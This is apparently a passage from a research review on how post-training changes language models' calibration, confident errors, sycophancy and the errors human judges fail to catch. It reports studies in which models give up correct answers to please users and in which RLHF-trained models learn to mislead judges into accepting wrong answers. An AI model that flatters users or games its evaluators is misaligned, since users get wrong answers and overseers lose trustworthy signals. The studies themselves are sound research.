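GPT-4's probabilities were still useful after post-training, despite the loss of calibration. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), answers to medical exam questions that GPT-4 gave with an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, compared with 55% for GPT-3.5's answers at a similar probability. This compares models of different generations, so it doesn't contradict the before-and-after result, but it shows that a newer model can be better calibrated than an older one despite any calibration lost in post-training.

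Confidence is easier to measure on multiple-choice questions, where the whole answer is one letter, than on open questions, where "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) therefore sampled many answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. They tested Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four sets of questions. Base models were reliably well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but post-trained models were not.

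Nakkiran and colleagues attribute base models' calibration to the pretraining objective. If a base model puts 70% of its probability on answers that are right only 60% of the time, lowering that probability would reduce its prediction error, and pretraining tends to make such easy improvements. Post-training mostly optimizes other objectives, so nothing forces the probabilities to stay accurate. The theory also predicts that step-by-step reasoning will break calibration, because the model can't predict at the start which answer it will reach. They found this even in base models. Comparing a base model that answers directly with a post-trained model that reasons first would therefore overstate the effect of post-training.

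### From no answer to a wrong answer

Training can change how often a model gives an answer, as well as how well calibrated its answers are. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) is the largest comparison of this kind. It covers 32 models released between 2020 and 2023: ten from OpenAI's GPT family, ten from Meta's LLaMA family and twelve from BLOOM, an open scientific project. Some were "raw" base models, and others were "shaped up" by instruction tuning, human feedback or output filters.

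The models did five kinds of task, each with its own measure of difficulty:

| Task | Example | What makes it harder |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Add 24427 and 7120 | More digits to carry |
| Anagrams | Find the word hidden in "ngiotuq" | More letters |
| Geography | Name the largest city within 98 km of Altea | A less well-known starting city |
| Science | Multiple-choice questions, from basic to graduate level | People's own ratings |
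| Transforming information | Put a patient's prescribed drugs in alphabetical order | Longer texts and more changes |

Zhou and colleagues put all five measures on one scale using a separate survey in which people judged how hard such questions were. They asked the models every question in 15 different wordings, collected about 4.2 million answers, and used pattern-matching rules to sort them into correct, incorrect and avoidant.

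Shaped-up models gave more correct answers than raw ones, but also more incorrect ones, because they avoided far fewer questions. Avoidance almost disappeared in GPT-4, but the change was smaller in the LLaMA family. Zhou and colleagues measure this change by the proportion of failures that are incorrect answers rather than avoidant ones, which does not show whether the total number of failures rose or fell. They call a high proportion "ultracrepidarianism", the habit of giving opinions on matters one knows nothing about.

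The finding that wrong answers replaced avoidant ones after post-training is solid, but it is weaker evidence that training removed caution the base models once had. "Avoidant" covers refusals and admissions of ignorance, but also output that doesn't answer the question, and base models mostly produced the last kind. A base model that responds to an anagram with unrelated text isn't being cautious. Training it to attempt an answer replaces a useless reply with a wrong one, but may not make the model any worse at recognizing its limits. Among the avoidant replies that remained after post-training, Zhou and colleagues found a shift towards admissions of ignorance, which they consider a good sign, though the shift was not consistent.

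Their results on difficulty don't depend on how one classifies a base model's rambling. As questions got harder, avoidance rarely rose faster than error, though a cautious model would avoid more of the harder questions. Accuracy fell on harder questions, so people could roughly predict which ones the models would fail, but the models weren't reliable at any level of difficulty. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy on the easiest questions. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly at medium and high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy tasks. A user who sees a model add 50-digit numbers will reasonably trust it with a four-digit sum, but the model may get that sum wrong.

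Zhou and colleagues also asked people, most of them not experts, to judge whether model outputs were correct. Participants rarely accepted wrong answers on easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, which are simple to check. They often accepted wrong answers on other questions, and they didn't become more suspicious as questions got harder.

### Scale or feedback

The GPT results can't separate the effect of feedback from that of size. Between the smallest GPT-3 model and GPT-4, OpenAI also changed the compute, data, training methods and filters. Only nine pairs of models in the study share the same pretraining. Six pair a BLOOM model with its BLOOMz version, which had supervised fine-tuning on many tasks but no human feedback. The other three pair a LLaMA-2 model with its chat version, whose training included both RLHF and supervised safety training.

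When Zhou and colleagues plotted the models with known training budgets, the shaped-up models avoided questions much less often and gave wrong answers much more often than raw models trained with similar amounts of computing. But wrong answers also became considerably more common with scale among the raw models, so size accounts for some of the shift even without feedback. BLOOMz shows the same pattern, which means that fine-tuning on example answers can also produce it. Zhou and colleagues suspect that developers' aims matter, since post-training has usually penalized answers that hedge. The experiments that rewarded admissions of ignorance partly support this view, because they show that a different reward can bring abstention back.

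Experts quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024) raised other objections. Andreas Kaltenbrunner doubted that many people use language models for anagrams or long additions. He and others noted that the study omitted newer systems, especially OpenAI's o1, which reasons before it answers. Pablo Haya Coll tried the study's example prompts on o1-preview by hand and saw a significant improvement where GPT-4 had failed. This informal test of correctness does not show whether o1's remaining failures were more often admissions of ignorance.

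### Confident errors in five pairs of models

*The Alignment Paradox*, a preprint by Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), compared five newer base models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, to their post-trained versions. Each model received 22,267 factual questions, 12,509 from PopQA and 9,758 from TriviaQA, a collection written by trivia enthusiasts. The models always gave their most probable answer, and a program checked it against a list of accepted names.

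A confident error here is a wrong answer whose average probability per token (a word or piece of a word) is at least 0.95. The average is a geometric mean:

$$\bar{p} = \left(p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_T\right)^{1/T}$$

If a name has three tokens and only the first is in doubt, a threshold of 0.95 requires a probability of about 0.86 for that token. The threshold is therefore less strict than it looks, and even less strict for longer answers.

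Confident errors became between 10 and 35 times as common. The percentages in this table follow from the counts that Huang and colleagues published:

| Model | Confident errors, base | Post-trained | Share of all errors, base | Post-trained | Confident answers that were right, base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 0.9% | 10.5% | 96% | 75% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 0.4% | 12.8% | 97% | 74% |
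| Llama-3.1-8B | 38 | 596 | 0.4% | 4.9% | 97% | 89% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 0.6% | 4.8% | 97% | 89% |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 1.0% | 16.5% | 96% | 77% |

The mix of errors changed in every pair, although most errors were still below the threshold. The last two columns show the effect on someone who filters answers by probability. Confident answers from the base models were right about as often as their probabilities implied. After post-training, the models gave many more confident answers, including many more right ones, but up to a quarter of the confident answers were wrong.

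When asked for the capital of Saskatchewan, which is Regina, Qwen3-8B answered Saskatoon, the province's largest city, with a probability of 0.987. In 44% of a sample of confident errors, the answer was closely related to the right one, such as another author of spy novels. Huang and colleagues did not sort the base models' errors in the same way, so these examples don't show that training made errors more plausible.

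### How far the counts can be trusted

Accuracy fell by about 8 to 11 points in all five pairs, which complicates the comparison. Mistral-7B made roughly 2,350 more errors after post-training, which exceeds its 1,366 confident errors. In principle, every confident error could therefore be on a question that the base model had answered correctly. The published totals don't show which questions each model got wrong, so this possibility can't be ruled out.

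Elsewhere in the preprint, a breakdown by question set shows accuracy rising, with Mistral-7B going from 28.5% to 38.2% on PopQA and from 45.1% to 59.6% on TriviaQA. The counts of confident errors also differ from the main results. Qwen3-8B's count rises from 92 to 924, a factor of 10 rather than the 35 in the main results. Huang and colleagues don't reconcile the two sets of figures.

With the alternative counts, confident errors still make up a larger share of all errors after post-training, rising from 0.4% to 14.0% in Mistral-7B and from 0.7% to 8.5% in Qwen3-8B. The share therefore increases whether accuracy rose or fell, but the exact multiples should be given little weight.

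String matching seems to have marked few correct answers as confident errors. Two annotators checked 500 of the confident errors without knowing which model had written them, and confirmed 493 as factual errors. They did not check the hesitant errors. If string matching rejected some correct but unusually worded answers there, the total error count is too high.

### The effect of the chat format

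To see how much the chat format contributes, Huang and colleagues also gave post-trained models a bare question followed by "A:", as one might prompt a base model. They counted confident errors in three conditions:

| Model | Base model | Post-trained, chat format | Post-trained, bare question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| Llama-3-8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

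Without the chat format, the post-trained models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the base models. But removing the format eliminated about half or more of the increase, leaving 51% of it in Mistral-7B, 34% in Qwen3-8B and 15% in Llama-3-8B. These results support a weaker claim than Huang and colleagues' conclusion that changes to the models' weights account for most of the effect. The prompts also differed slightly, because the base models were given an additional instruction and two sample answers.

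A large effect of format doesn't rule out post-training as a cause, since training teaches a model how to behave in a chat. Other evidence also points to the format. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* cites a finding that instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer when the user supplies it. Some of the overconfidence may therefore come from the model's role as the assistant in a conversation, and tests without a conversation would miss that part.

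### Which stage is responsible

Huang and colleagues then followed two openly documented models from one training stage to the next. Tülu 3, built on Llama-3.1-8B, is the more informative of the two because its answers stayed about three tokens long throughout. Entropy in the table measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible first tokens, so a lower value means the probability is more concentrated.

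| Checkpoint | Confident errors | Confident answers that were right | First-token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 63 | 96% | 3.63 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 258 | 92% | 2.82 |
| After DPO | 621 | 88% | 2.15 |
| After RLVR | 852 | 87% | 1.94 |

Supervised fine-tuning quadrupled the number of confident errors, DPO added the most, and RLVR raised the count by another 37%. The preprint attributes most of the increase to DPO and describes RLVR as continuing the same process. Neither model went through RLHF with a separate reward model, so the results don't show how that would have affected confident errors.

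The pattern was different in the other series, from Mistral-7B to a chat model called Zephyr. Confident errors fell from 186 to 13 after supervised fine-tuning, then rose to 655 after DPO. Huang and colleagues attribute the fall to longer answers, because the fine-tuned model wrote whole sentences and ordinary variation in wording lowered the average probability. With the threshold at 0.80 instead of 0.95, the fine-tuned model made slightly more confident errors than the base model, 1,473 against 1,341.

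Length could distort the DPO result in the opposite direction. Zephyr's wrong answers averaged 41 tokens. If only the first token is uncertain, an answer of 14 or more tokens averages above 0.95 even when that first token has a probability of 0.5. First-token entropy avoids this problem, and it also fell at both stages, from 3.15 to 1.98 and then to 0.70.

Studies disagree most about supervised fine-tuning. In a family of models based on Mistral-7B, Nakkiran and colleagues found that the DPO version was badly miscalibrated and the version with only supervised fine-tuning much less so. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compares copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct trained on the same data by supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and DPO. Supervised fine-tuning gave an expected calibration error of 0.034 and restored calibration in a model already trained with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement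 learning and DPO did not fix the underlying miscalibration.

This disagreement may arise because supervised fine-tuning can help or harm calibration, depending on the examples. The data in *Know When You're Wrong* came from the tasks used for testing and included exercises in which the model evaluated answers. For open questions, the example answers were the model's own correct ones. Tülu's examples were a general mixture, which need not teach a model to distinguish what it knows from what it doesn't.

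Results are more consistent for reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-8B this way on mathematics problems and tested it on a mathematics competition. Its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its calibration error rose from 0.312 to 0.362, even though accuracy improved. No humans judged the answers, so a human preference for confident answers can't explain this result. The odds equation offers a simpler explanation. Rewarding correct answers concentrates probability on a few of them, and this concentration may carry over to questions the model gets wrong.

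There is a plausible reason why RLHF in the strict sense would cause overconfidence, but less direct evidence that it does. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites earlier work showing that reward models used with PPO often score confident answers higher whether or not they are correct. Training on such scores would teach overconfidence. *The Alignment Paradox* comes closest to testing RLHF with a short DPO run on 3,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's human preference dataset. The run raised confident errors in an already post-trained Mistral-7B from 1,615 to 1,718, or about 6%. This effect is much smaller than the 14-fold difference between the base and finished models.

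### Errors that come back

High-probability errors tend to recur when a model is asked the same question again, which affects even readers who never see the probability. Huang and colleagues took questions that had produced confident errors and sampled ten more answers to each, with moderate randomness. The errors recurred with the same wrong name 68.4% of the time in Mistral-7B and 72.3% in Qwen3-8B. Some of this repetition follows from how the questions were selected, since an answer with a very high probability is bound to recur.

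Researchers can look for errors by asking a model the same question several times and checking whether its answers disagree. In the base models, a wrong answer showed more disagreement than a right one 78% of the time. In the post-trained models this fell to 51%, which made the check barely better than guessing.

Instructions can still make models somewhat more cautious, but they also suppress right answers. When Huang and colleagues told Qwen3-8B to reply "I do not know" unless completely confident, the instruction removed 75% of its confident errors and 35% of its confident right answers. The test used equal numbers of each, but in the main results the right ones outnumber the wrong ones by about three to one. At the same rates, the instruction would remove roughly 1,790 right answers and 1,320 wrong ones from those results. In Mistral-7B, it removed only 8% of confident errors.

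### Limiting the push towards certainty

Huang and colleagues trace the problem in DPO to a loss that keeps falling as the gap between the preferred and rejected answers widens. If *u* is β times the gap, the loss is −log σ(*u*), and its slope is −σ(−*u*). The slope's magnitude shrinks from 0.12 at *u* = 2 to 0.002 at *u* = 6 but never reaches zero. Training can therefore always lower the loss a little by making the model more certain, including on questions where it has no knowledge to justify a preference.

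Their remedy puts a ceiling on *u*, beyond which the model gains nothing:

$$u_{\max} = 3.8 \times e^{-H/\ln V}$$

Here *H* is the starting model's first-token entropy and *V* is the number of tokens in its vocabulary. If the starting model puts all its probability on one token, the ceiling is 3.8. If it spreads its probability evenly over the vocabulary, the ceiling drops to 1.4, so training can't push the model as far.

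They trained the post-trained Mistral-7B further, with and without the ceiling. After eight passes through the data, the model trained with ordinary DPO made 2,409 confident errors, and the one trained with the ceiling made 1,559, or 35.3% fewer. Accuracy fell to 43.8% with ordinary DPO but stayed at 47.6% with the ceiling.

The headline reduction depends on the long training run; after one pass, it was 2.4%. The model made 1,615 confident errors before this training, and eight passes with the ceiling removed only about 3% of them, so the ceiling mainly prevented an increase. ECE with the ceiling still worsened, from 0.279 after one pass to 0.332 after eight. On Qwen3-8B, ordinary DPO didn't widen the gaps much, and the ceiling made no real difference.

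### Other measures of confidence

Results can also change with how and when researchers measure confidence. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) compares models' confidence before and after they reason. The model trained with reinforcement learning was poorly calibrated before reasoning. Supervised fine-tuning tended to make completed chains of reasoning look alike, so confidence measured after reasoning was less useful for telling good answers from bad ones. A calibration score taken after reasoning can therefore rank training methods differently from one taken before it.

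*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* cites evidence that the confidence instruction-tuned models state in words is better calibrated than the probabilities they assign to their answers. Huang and colleagues measured only probabilities, so the errors they count as confident are wrong answers that a model was very likely to produce. The model might have expressed doubt about some of them if asked.

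## Comparisons before and after post-training: giving way to the user

Many researchers blame post-training for sycophancy, even though it also makes models more certain of their answers, which should make it harder to talk them out of a correct one. Studies from 2026 trace sycophancy to different stages of training (pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and preference training), partly because they use the term for different behaviors.

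### The early evidence

In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Perez, Ringer and colleagues measured how often models agree with a user's opinions. In their test, a user describes their background and beliefs, then asks which of two positions the model supports on a question of politics, philosophy or language-processing research. The score is the share of answers that match the user's view. According to Yao and colleagues, large pretrained models already tended to agree with the user, and RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency. In *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), Yang, Zehr and colleagues reran the test on three open base models, which sided with the user 71 to 72% of the time. If the opinions were balanced, a model that ignored the user's description would match their view about half the time.

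However, the blogger nostalgebraist reran the research questions in 2023 and found that OpenAI's base models were at most very slightly sycophantic. Yao and colleagues cite this rerun.

The case against RLHF comes mainly from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). They found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested, across four kinds of open-ended task. In the HH-RLHF preference data, they found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one. Shapira and colleagues later formalized how such a bias passes into the reward model.

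Sharma and colleagues also tracked sycophancy while reinforcement learning trained a 52-billion-parameter model that Perez and colleagues had also studied. The model became more likely to adjust its feedback and factual answers to suit users, but its tendency to repeat their mistakes showed no clear trend. The two groups' results are compatible, because RLHF may leave a model's agreement with users' opinions roughly unchanged from pretraining and still make it more likely to change its factual answers to suit them.

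### Firmness, push and flips

The number of answers a model changes depends on both how strongly a claim influences the model and how firmly it held its answers beforehand. Yao and colleagues measured these two factors separately in 13 checkpoints with 7 to 8 billion parameters from five families: OLMo-2, Llama-3.1, Tülu-3 (which starts from the Llama-3.1 base model), Qwen2.5 and Mistral.

Yao and colleagues gave each model multiple-choice questions from four datasets, including 20 questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Each question appeared once on its own and again with an added sentence, such as "I think the answer is B". Forty templates varied who made the claim, how reliable that person was and how strongly it was stated. They then measured the probability the model gave each letter just before it answered.

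Firmness is the lead of the model's own answer over the suggested one before the claim appears, and push is how much of that lead the claim removes:

$$\text{firmness} = \log \frac{p_{\text{before}}(\text{own})}{p_{\text{before}}(\text{suggested})}$$

$$\text{push} = \text{firmness} - \log \frac{p_{\text{after}}(\text{own})}{p_{\text{after}}(\text{suggested})}$$

A flip occurs when the suggested option becomes the model's answer, so the push must be at least as large as the firmness. In this invented example, the user suggests the same wrong answer to two models and the push is 2 for both, which divides the odds by about 7.4:

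| | Less firm model | Firmer model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right answer, before | 60% | 96% |
| Probability of the suggested answer, before | 20% | 2% |
| Odds of right over suggested, before | 3 to 1 | 48 to 1 |
| Firmness | 1.1 | 3.9 |
| Odds after a push of 2 | 0.4 to 1 | 6.5 to 1 |
| Result | Flips | Keeps its answer |

A count of flips would rate the second model as less sycophantic, although the claim shifted its odds by the same factor.

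Real models differ in the same way. Post-training typically made a model's lead for its answer over the nearest rival two to twenty times larger, while accuracy usually moved by only a few points. As a result, released models changed their answers less often than their base models when the claim was in the prompt, even though the claim pushed them at least as strongly. According to Yao and colleagues, *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026) also found that instruction tuning mainly makes models firmer. Firmer models resist users' corrections as well as their bad suggestions, so firmness isn't always an advantage.

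### Deference to a claim in the prompt

Every base model that Yao and colleagues tested already gave more weight to some sources than to others. For each base model and the released models trained from it, they made ten comparisons between sources, such as whether a professor sways the model more than a stranger who is nearly always wrong. Across the model families and datasets, the same source had more influence in both the base and released models in 196 of 200 cases.

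Some of the push toward a suggested answer is not deference, since merely mentioning an option ("One of the listed options is B") had between half and all of the effect of a professor's endorsement. Beyond the effect of a mention, an endorsement from a professor or the user multiplied the odds of the suggested answer by about 2.7 in the base models and by roughly 7 to 55 in the released versions of OLMo-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. In the Llama-3.1 family, this added effect was about the same before and after post-training.

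Credibility doesn't fully explain the ranking. Deferring to a professor can be sensible when a model is unsure, but on MMLU, a user who insisted on an answer generally influenced the models more than a professor who insisted. Size changed this balance even without post-training. In the Qwen2.5 base models, a plain statement from the user had more influence than one from a professor at 7 billion parameters, but less at 72 billion.

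### Giving way to an objection

In the conversational test, the model answers first and the user then replies. One reply is "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", which gives no reason and names no alternative. Another is "I think the answer is X", where X is a wrong option. Yao and colleagues sorted the questions each model had answered correctly into five equal groups by firmness. The table gives the share of right answers that the models then gave up on MMLU:

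| User's reply | Answers | Base models | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare objection | Least firm fifth | At most 20%, except in Qwen2.5 | Over 50% in released models, nearly all in Llama-3.1 |
| Bare objection | Firmest fifth | Near 0% | 6–52% |
| Wrong alternative | Firmest fifth | 0% in Mistral, about half in Llama-3.1 | About a quarter in Qwen2.5, a third to three quarters in Tülu-3, nearly all in Llama-3.1 and Mistral, all in OLMo-2 |

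Every post-trained checkpoint abandoned more correct answers than its base model after a bare objection, at every level of firmness. The behavior was already present after supervised fine-tuning. In Tülu-3 it peaked at that stage and DPO reduced it, but in OLMo-2 it grew with each later stage.

Naming an alternative had a stronger effect, and firmness protected answers much less. "I think the answer is X" changed 12 to 52% of post-trained models' right answers when it came in the prompt, but 61 to 100% when it came as a reply. Yao and colleagues call this compliance, because a model that treated the reply as evidence would give up uncertain answers more readily than firm ones. If users who name a different answer are right 80% of the time, their reply should shift the odds by a factor of about four, enough to overturn a lead of 3 to 1 but not 48 to 1.

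The finding that base models withstand a bare objection comes from only three models, since the OLMo-2 base model stopped answering with a letter in the second turn. There was also an exception in a dataset whose questions had only two options. Base models don't resist all pressure, since the Llama-3.1 base model gave up about half its right answers when the user named an alternative. The conversations had two turns, and the models answered with a single letter without reasoning first, so models that reason might behave differently.

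### Why other studies reach different answers

The sharpest conflict is with Yang and colleagues, who followed three open models through their training stages. Their first test has the model answer mathematics and medical questions in its own words, then presents rebuttals that escalate from a simple objection to arguments with citations. The second is the opinion test from 2022. The third scores answers to personal questions for flattering habits such as validating the user or accepting a doubtful premise. The figures are percentages of sycophantic responses:

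| Test | Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuttals | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
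| Personal advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

In the rebuttal test, the base models gave way most, the reverse of what Yao and colleagues found. Tülu 3 starts from the same base model in both studies, so the choice of models alone can't explain the difference. Part of it comes from the rebuttals, which included arguments as well as bare objections. Base models may also be less stable, and the score counts every change from a right answer to a wrong one, including changes that would have happened without any pressure.

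Such changes can be common. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) included a neutral remark from the user as a control, and OLMo-3 7B, at the end of its first pretraining stage, changed its verdict after that remark 46% of the time. Still, these differences may not explain everything. When the user named an alternative in Yao and colleagues' test, Tülu-3 gave way more often overall than its base model, but in the rebuttal test it gave way less often.

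The evidence on claims in the prompt also conflicts. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven kinds of misleading cue, including suggested answers and mislabeled examples. Four of five base models flipped their answers less than 4% as often as their post-trained versions. The Llama-3.1 base model flipped 11 times, and its post-trained version about 5,950 times. In OLMo-2, the flip rate rose from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after supervised fine-tuning.

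Yao and colleagues try to reconcile the studies by distinguishing flips from push. This can't fully explain the disagreement, because the base models flipped more in their own prompt tests. Most of Gupta and colleagues' cues were not opinions from the user, which may account for some of the difference, but nobody has tested both sets of cues under the same conditions.

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) found that directions for several personas, including a sycophantic one, form in OLMo-3's internal activity within the first 0.22% of pretraining. Strengthening the sycophantic direction made the finished model more sycophantic. But a model needs some representation of flattery to write dialogue for a flatterer, so finding this direction doesn't show how often the model gives way to the user.

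Yao and colleagues also cite *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) as evidence that small base models abandon right answers about half the time (40.7% for Gemma-3 and 51.7% for Llama-3.2). But the models tested were probably post-trained assistants. In that paper, "base" means the model without the researchers' intervention, and the sample replies include "You are absolutely correct to question me!" If the models were post-trained, the result fits Yao and colleagues' findings.

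### When a base model has already seen instructions

Comparisons of base and post-trained models assume that pretraining contains nothing like post-training, but this is no longer reliably true. Huang and Cai tested 741 checkpoints from 30 model lineages, some from early in pretraining. They wrote the model's first verdict on a moral question themselves, had the user disagree, and measured how much more often the model changed its verdict than it did after a neutral remark. In OLMo-3 7B, this difference rose from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 training steps late in pretraining, when developers added data containing instructions. In Apertus 8B, it stayed low until supervised fine-tuning, which raised it from 10 to 27 points.

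In most lineages, the model already gave way to the user before post-training, which then raised the rate in some lineages and lowered it in others, typically by about 11 points. The models were given moral verdicts to defend, so this doesn't directly contradict Yao and colleagues' result, which concerned models' own factual answers. But it suggests that instruction-like data can make models give way at whatever stage of training developers introduce it.

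This may also explain why Qwen2.5 was the only base model that often gave up its less firm answers after a bare objection, and the only one that Gupta and colleagues found to flip more than its post-trained version. They note that its developers used earlier post-trained models to filter pretraining data and write some of it, though they could not test whether this was the cause.

### What preference training adds

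The studies agree more about preference training than about base models. Under pushback, Tülu 3 became less sycophantic after DPO in all three studies that measured it, while OLMo-2 and OLMo 3 became more sycophantic. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) traced the difference to how developers made the preference pairs.

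Blank and colleagues challenged models' answers in 11 ways, using 1,000 questions that every model had answered correctly. OLMo 3 gave way 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after DPO. In about half of OLMo 3's preference pairs, a large model (Qwen3-32B) had written the preferred answer and a small one (Qwen3-0.6B) the rejected answer. The large model was 22.5 times as likely to give way as the small one.

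To test whether this gap mattered, Blank and colleagues trained new copies on these pairs alone. The model trained with the original labels gave way to the user 35% of the time, compared with 0.6% when the labels were swapped so that training favored the small model's answers. They then rebuilt Tülu 3's preference data using the same large and small models. Training on the rebuilt data more than doubled Tülu 3's sycophancy, whereas the original data had slightly reduced it.

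The data contained almost no conversations in which a user disputed an answer. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a false premise, that answer was preferred only 10.6% of the time. DPO therefore appears to have transferred a general difference between the two models, including a tendency to give way that the pairs didn't show. This is an example of behavior spreading between prompts, which the odds equation leaves out. It also differs from the mechanism Sharma and colleagues proposed, because no human preference for agreement was involved.

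Later training can also add sycophancy even when it doesn't use preference pairs. In Yang and colleagues' table, the largest increase after supervised fine-tuning came during RLVR, the final stage of OLMo 3's training, when the model's agreement with opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5%.

### A new error or an old one

Many base models already agree with users' opinions and defer to claims in the prompt, and post-training strengthens these tendencies in some model families. The best candidate for a new error is dropping a firmly held factual answer when the user objects without giving a reason. The base models almost never did this, while post-trained models did it 6 to 52% of the time. The base models did sometimes give up loosely held answers, so post-training is better described as amplifying that error.

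In these data, supervised fine-tuning is the stage most consistently linked to higher rates of giving way to the user. Preference training can raise or lower the rate, depending on its data. OLMo, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3 were all trained with DPO or a similar method instead of RLHF with a separate reward model, so their checkpoints can't be used to measure how much sycophancy RLHF itself adds. Reinforcement learning increased some forms of sycophancy in both direct tests, Sharma and colleagues' training run and Shapira and colleagues' PPO comparison.

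Post-training can also change which questions a model gives way on, even when it barely changes how often the model gives way. Huang and Cai tried to predict which questions each released model would give way on, after accounting for the verdicts it changed without pressure. For Tülu-3 8B, results from its own DPO checkpoint removed 85% of the remaining prediction error, while results from a different model trained from the same base removed only 19%. Two assistants with the same base model and similar sycophancy scores can therefore give way on different questions, so testing one is a poor way to predict which questions the other will fail on.

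## Experiments on whether people notice the errors

How noticeable an error is depends on the reader, so researchers have to test it with people. A local historian would immediately spot a wrong opening date for a bridge, while a tourist might have to spend ten minutes searching online. Each result therefore applies only to the judges in that study and the time and tools they had.

The usual measure is the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that a judge accepts as right:

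$$\text{false positive rate} = \frac{\text{wrong answers accepted}}{\text{all wrong answers}}$$

The judge's error rate is broader, because it also counts right answers that the judge rejects. In this invented example, half of a model's 100 answers are wrong both before and after training:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 40 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 20 of 50 | 32 of 50 |
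| Approval | 60% | 72% |
| Judge's error rate | 30% | 42% |
| False positive rate | 40% | 64% |

A developer who tracked only approval would see a 12-point gain, although the model answers no better than before. False positives matter most when the judgments are used for further training. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) points out that each one rewards an invalid solution.

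### The same wrong answers, before and after RLHF

Zhou and colleagues had found that people often accept wrong answers on tasks that are hard to check. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes this worse. They had people judge models' answers before and after training with PPO. The models had been through supervised fine-tuning before PPO, so the comparison isolates the reinforcement-learning stage, which most comparisons of released models cannot do.

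The first task was reading comprehension. The model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. The judges were 35 people hired online, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the passage, but it was about 5,000 tokens long and would take most people 15 minutes to read. In the second task, the model wrote Python programs to solve algorithmic problems. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own test cases.

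Wen and colleagues used two reward models for reading comprehension, a task-specific one trained on people's verdicts on answers with arguments and a general one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare the answers of two models. There was too little human data on programming to train a reward model, so they rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This imitated the judges, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. The reward's correlation with the judges' verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation of 0.63 between judges. Strictly speaking, though, this reward makes the programming run a case of RLVR with weak tests.

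| Task and reward | Judges' error rate, before | After | False positive rate, before | After | Rise in approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% | 6.0 points |
| Reading, general | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% | 14.3 points |

Correctness barely increased in any of the three settings. With the task-specific reward, the judges ended up less accurate than chance. False positives rose by 24 points in that setting but approval rose by only 6, so the judges were probably also rejecting more correct answers, rather than just becoming more lenient.

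Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rates only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong. This rules out the possibility that training had just corrected the obvious errors and left the subtle ones. In the reading task, each question had two options, so both versions must have picked the same wrong answer and differed only in how they argued for it.

Carelessness doesn't explain the result either. The judges didn't know which version they were assessing, and they were paid more for correct verdicts. In the reading task they used their full three minutes for both versions, and in the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. Between 71% and 90% of the judges, depending on the setting, made more errors when assessing the trained model's output.

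### What the persuasive errors looked like

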